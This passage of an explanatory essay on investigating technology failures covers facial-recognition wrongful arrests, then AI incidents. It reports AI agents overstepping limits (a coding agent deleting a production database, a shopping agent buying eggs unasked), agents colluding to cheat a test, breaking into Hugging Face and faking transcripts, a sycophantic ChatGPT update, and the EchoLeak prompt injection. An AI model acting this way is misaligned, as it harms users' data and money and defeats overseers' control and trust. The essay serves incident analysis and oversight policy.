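Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the settlement gave Williams and the ACLU some but not all of what they wanted. Williams told reporters he would prefer that the police not use the technology at all.

### The Rite Aid order

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Staff followed, searched and expelled customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned the company for five years from using facial recognition in its stores.

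According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before or after installing it. The company allowed poor-quality photographs into its gallery, gave staff little training and did not tell them that alerts could be false. It had no procedure for tracking false alerts, so it could not have known the system's failure rate. False matches were more common in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and Rite Aid had installed the system mainly in non-white areas.

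Detroit's settlement let police keep using facial recognition under new procedures, while the FTC barred a retailer from using it. The difference makes sense because a detective has days to look for other evidence, and a court can insist on it. A shop assistant has a few seconds before the customer leaves and may have only the alert to go on.

### Misuse or the wrong tool

Biometric Update argues that the police usually make the mistakes, not the software. It suggests that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look like the suspect. The argument has considerable merit. Police coached a witness, ignored a pregnancy and left facts out of a warrant application, and every police force that uses the software responsibly tells its officers to treat a match as a lead.

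Written rules alone have a poor record of preventing wrongful arrests. New York's police have a detailed protocol under which a match does not justify an arrest, yet in April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. In another case, the software found no match for a poor surveillance image, so a detective who thought the suspect resembled the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a picture of Harrelson instead. Trained officers in several states keep making similar mistakes, so anyone who sells or buys the technology should expect more of them.

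Opponents conclude that the police should not use facial recognition. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned it, according to Yu and Wessler. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, calls live facial recognition a mass surveillance tool that could make London feel "like an open prison". That objection would apply even if the software never made a false match. In 2026 a British court found that the Met's policy complied with human rights law.

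Facial recognition also has benefits. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years, and police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in a year, over a quarter of them involving violence against women and girls. Since the start of 2024, the force has made more than 2,100 arrests with live cameras and charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. These totals don't show how many of the same people officers would have caught without the cameras, or what else they could have done with the time. Deployments can also yield nothing, as the railway trial did.

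The case against live cameras rests mainly on privacy and on their uneven results, since false alerts now seem to be rare. When police search with poor images from a crime scene, the stronger objection is the risk of arresting the wrong person. For these searches, the evidence favours a rule close to Detroit's, because police could not have made most of the fourteen known arrests if they had needed independent evidence. At least seven followed a tainted line-up, and in others the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of two pictures.

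A rule like this needs someone outside the police to enforce it, as the court does in Detroit and Indiana now does through state law. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests making police forces publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests and how often the match is wrong. Without those figures, a city deciding whether to ban the technology has to weigh a few thousand arrests against fourteen known mistakes, and it doesn't know how many others there were.

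## Language models and AI agents: company post-mortems and outside investigations

Much of the detail about language model failures comes from company post-mortems, whereas much of the public evidence about wrongful arrests came out through lawsuits. Two post-mortems from 2025 explain how models that had passed their tests got worse in use.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

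OpenAI published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. Staff could see by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

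The cause was in the training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, though it called this an early assessment. OpenAI did not report a but-for test, which would have meant retraining the model without each change in turn.

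The update did well on fixed sets of questions, and users liked it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to release the update.

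The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because it relied on users' approval, which had also helped to train the model. It therefore couldn't show whether approval was a faulty measure.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even small updates. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they cannot see whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch.

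### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time, none of them in the models themselves.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | From 4 September |
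| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code | 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 to 12 September |

The third fault resembles Waymo's school bus defect, in which a reasonable update interacted badly with older software. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then affected users.

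The company did not start investigating until late August, because the early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Engineers did not at first connect the jump to the change. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

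Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups first. It says these missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another possible reason is that test scores barely change when few requests are misrouted. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, but only 50% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.24 points, far less than the 2.5 points or so it could vary by chance. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 4.8 points, which engineers would probably notice if they were testing the live service in that hour.

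An error in a small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were likely to go there too.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the live service, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

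In April 2026, Anthropic reported that another three overlapping changes had made Claude Code worse, and that neither staff use nor its evaluations had reproduced the problem at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Meanwhile, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 of her session files and found a measurable decline.

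The repeat suggests that "more sensitive evaluations" was too vague a remedy. It doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promises, because these faults came from changes to a product rather than to servers. The 2026 promises are easier to check, at least for staff. More employees will use the exact public build, and every system prompt change will go through a broad set of tests for each model.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

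PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on.

The company's founder describes the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation,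 and the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the missing data by Monday. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated that Monday and describes "significant data loss", although the data had been recovered by then.

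Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane says every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab says the company offers narrower ones, but concedes that its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also says Railway kept the backups on the volume that the agent deleted. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster copies elsewhere, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Abdelwahab's account of the backups, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell its customer whether the data still existed.

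Both men agree that the token had far more power than it needed and that the deletion took effect immediately. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could undo them, but its interface for other software did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its safety rules. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an answer afterwards, when asked, and it may not match what led to the action. The rule the agent quoted also covers less than Crane suggests. It forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent deleted the data through Railway.

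### System, context and cognitive errors

Methods such as HFACS were built around human operators, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt that approach to AI agents. They sort contributing factors into three groups:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the feedback and learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code connecting the model to users and tools.
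- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: the task, the tools available and the information the agent meets.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come closest to the harm. Applied to PocketOS, the framework gives roughly this:

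| Group | Possible factor | Evidence needed | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Instructions that named git commands but not other deletions | Full system prompt and project rules | One rule, as the agent quoted it |
| System | Scaffolding that let a destructive command through | Cursor's component logs | None beyond the outcome |
| Context | A token with too much power in a readable file | Token permissions | Both companies agree |
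| Context | Immediate deletion without confirmation | Documentation for Railway's interface | Both companies agree |
| Cognitive: understanding | Assuming that only staging was at risk | Reasoning written before the deletion | The agent's later explanation |
| Cognitive: decision | Deleting data instead of asking Crane | The same reasoning, plus the commands it ran | The command, and the later explanation |

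The evidence is strongest for the contextual factors, which also have the most dependable remedies. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo, regardless of the model's reasoning. Clearer instructions might also have helped, but only if the agent had followed them.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep three kinds of record. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. System documentation covers versions and changes. Tool records show what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after. An incident report would contain only the less sensitive parts of these records, and investigators could ask for the rest. In serious cases, they may also need access to the model itself to rerun the event.

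The model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it can reveal factors in all three groups, while a change log covers only the system. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. The records may also be deleted. In 2025 Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for the company to keep nothing.

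One example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private information. Public notices described what could happen, but not whether Copilot had misidentified the email's hidden instructions as the user's or had correctly identified their source and followed them anyway. These two failures need different fixes.

The framework has no level for management, which HFACS and CAST both include. The mix of reward signals in OpenAI's sycophantic update fits well as a system factor. OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts, which was the last chance to stop the update before it reached users, doesn't fit easily into any of the three groups.

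### Two catalogues of agent failures

General incident databases seldom record what an agent was allowed to do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill this gap with 487 public records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It codes every record in the same fields and marks a field as unknown if the source leaves it unclear. The last column applies the registry's main fields to PocketOS.

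| Field | What it records | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure route | A real attack, a reported vulnerability, a research demonstration, or a failure with no attacker | Failure with no attacker |
| Realised harm | Whether a real party suffered the consequence | Yes |
| Autonomy | The most independence the agent showed in the event, on four levels | Semi-autonomous |
| Causal role | Whether the agent acted, was the target, or gave output that a person acted on | Agent acted |
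| Type of AI | Generative, another autonomous system, or not AI | Generative |
| Surface | The kind of system involved, from 12 options | Coding agent |
| Trigger | The route to the failure, in eight families | Autonomous action with no attacker |
| Safeguards | Controls that the source mentions | Written rules |

Of 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Most of the others were weaknesses that researchers had found or demonstrated. Realised harm was far more common in failures with no attacker, occurring in 87 of 92 such cases across the whole registry. Yet all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security test that the researchers compared with the registry, involve an attacker. An agent could therefore pass every case and still fail without an attacker, as Cursor's did.

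The share of records with realised harm rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing the rise to autonomy. Records about assistants come mostly from researchers reporting weaknesses, while records about fully autonomous systems more often come from failures in the field.

Making a field mandatory also doesn't help when nobody has published the information. The registry has no information on the outcome of safeguards for 390 of its 487 records, and none on the level of tool access for any of them. Tool access was central to the PocketOS case, and it became public only because two companies argued about it. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels, so there is no independent measure of their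 agreement.

Wang and colleagues, whose search of two databases is described in the discussion of counting, looked at what people could do when an agent failed. They reviewed 695 incidents and grouped the failures into 12 types by stage.

| Stage | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear role of the agent; unclear source of information; limited visibility; insufficient control; boundary violation |
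| When something is wrong | Undetected failure; no time to intervene; failed attempt to intervene or hand over; no effective repair |
| Over time | Drift in behaviour; growth of delegated authority; unhealthy dependency |

Boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the person asked, appeared in 261 incidents. For each incident, the researchers recorded whether the person took part in every step (low autonomy) or the agent worked alone for a while (high autonomy). All 12 failure types occurred at both levels, but in different forms. At low autonomy, for example, an image tool lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional portrait. At high autonomy, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card.

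Wang and colleagues use the PocketOS deletion as an example of "no time to intervene". The deletion took nine seconds, which left little chance to press a stop button, so closer supervision, which a reviewer might recommend, could not have prevented it. The same model would have been much less dangerous if it had needed approval to delete anything. They argue from cases like this that companies should evaluate the whole arrangement, including what users can see, stop and undo, as well as the model.

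The study's coders agreed well on the types of failure, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93. In a random sample of 280 records the search had left out, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total, though none of the 23 needed a new category.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation of OpenAI's agents rather than in a deployed product. California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold, and no authority ordered an outside review. The Decoder reports that METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigation. OpenAI agreed to give a small team access. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of the team's report,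 names Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because the first data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment, although OpenAI covered the computing costs.

The team looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. This is shorter than the 18 days Mission Local reported. OpenAI and METR both published their findings on 26 August (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

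About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how that system worked, although early reports said they wanted to steal the test answers.

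Given the correction, guarding the answers is not enough, though OpenAI could have concentrated on that if the agents had wanted answers. Agents that already have the answers, but expect the scorer to reject them, still have a reason to attack whatever might reveal how the scoring works.

The investigators could not establish how training had produced this behaviour, one of the questions METR had said such inquiries should answer. OpenAI had blocked access to the main model involved, even for its own researchers, so nobody could rerun it with different instructions or a different test. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the team had activity logs but lacked the system access needed to test most system factors.

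According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the team examined contained fakery. There were far too many transcripts for three people to read, so the team relied on OpenAI's models to analyse them, mainly one that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case the analysis badly understated how deceptive an agent had been, but METR found no specific evidence that the model had done this on purpose. A model from another company would have been a useful check.

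OpenAI could also remove material from the report before publication. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers cannot verify this, but the findings are unflattering enough to suggest that OpenAI did not control them.

### Making outside investigations compulsory

OpenAI told EU authorities about the break-in, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends seven changes to the law in the EU and the American states:

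1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbours", which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
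7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third proposal is the most demanding. Companies can object that investigators would need access to unreleased models, trade secrets and private conversations, which could leak. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem. They suggest reducing the risk by letting investigators work on the company's premises, as METR's team did, though some risk would remain.

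Qualified investigators may also be hard to find, because regulators may lack the expertise and many of the people who have it work for the companies or depend on them for access. An inquiry can also be expensive. METR estimated that its six-day review used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's list prices. A large developer can afford that, but a start-up may not be able to, so a compulsory scheme would need public funding or would have to cover only very serious incidents.

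Forcing companies to cooperate might also make them less candid. A developer that expects an investigation to end in a lawsuit has a reason to keep fewer records. GovAI's safe harbours and preservation rules are partly meant to address this, as is the American practice of keeping NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. But a safe harbour that is too generous could protect a company that ignored obvious warnings.

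These are good reasons to limit compulsory investigations to rare, serious events, but weaker reasons to rely on companies to invite investigators. METR's review was useful, but OpenAI chose the dates and terms, and another company could have refused to be reviewed.

Investigators also depend on employees to tell them which records exist and what to ask about. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

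The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and an employee's good motives don't make every disclosure acceptable. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator, the next investigators will learn less, whichever account is true. A safe harbour for companies would not solve this, so a law on compulsory investigations would also have to protect employees who answer investigators' questions and give them a secure way to do it.
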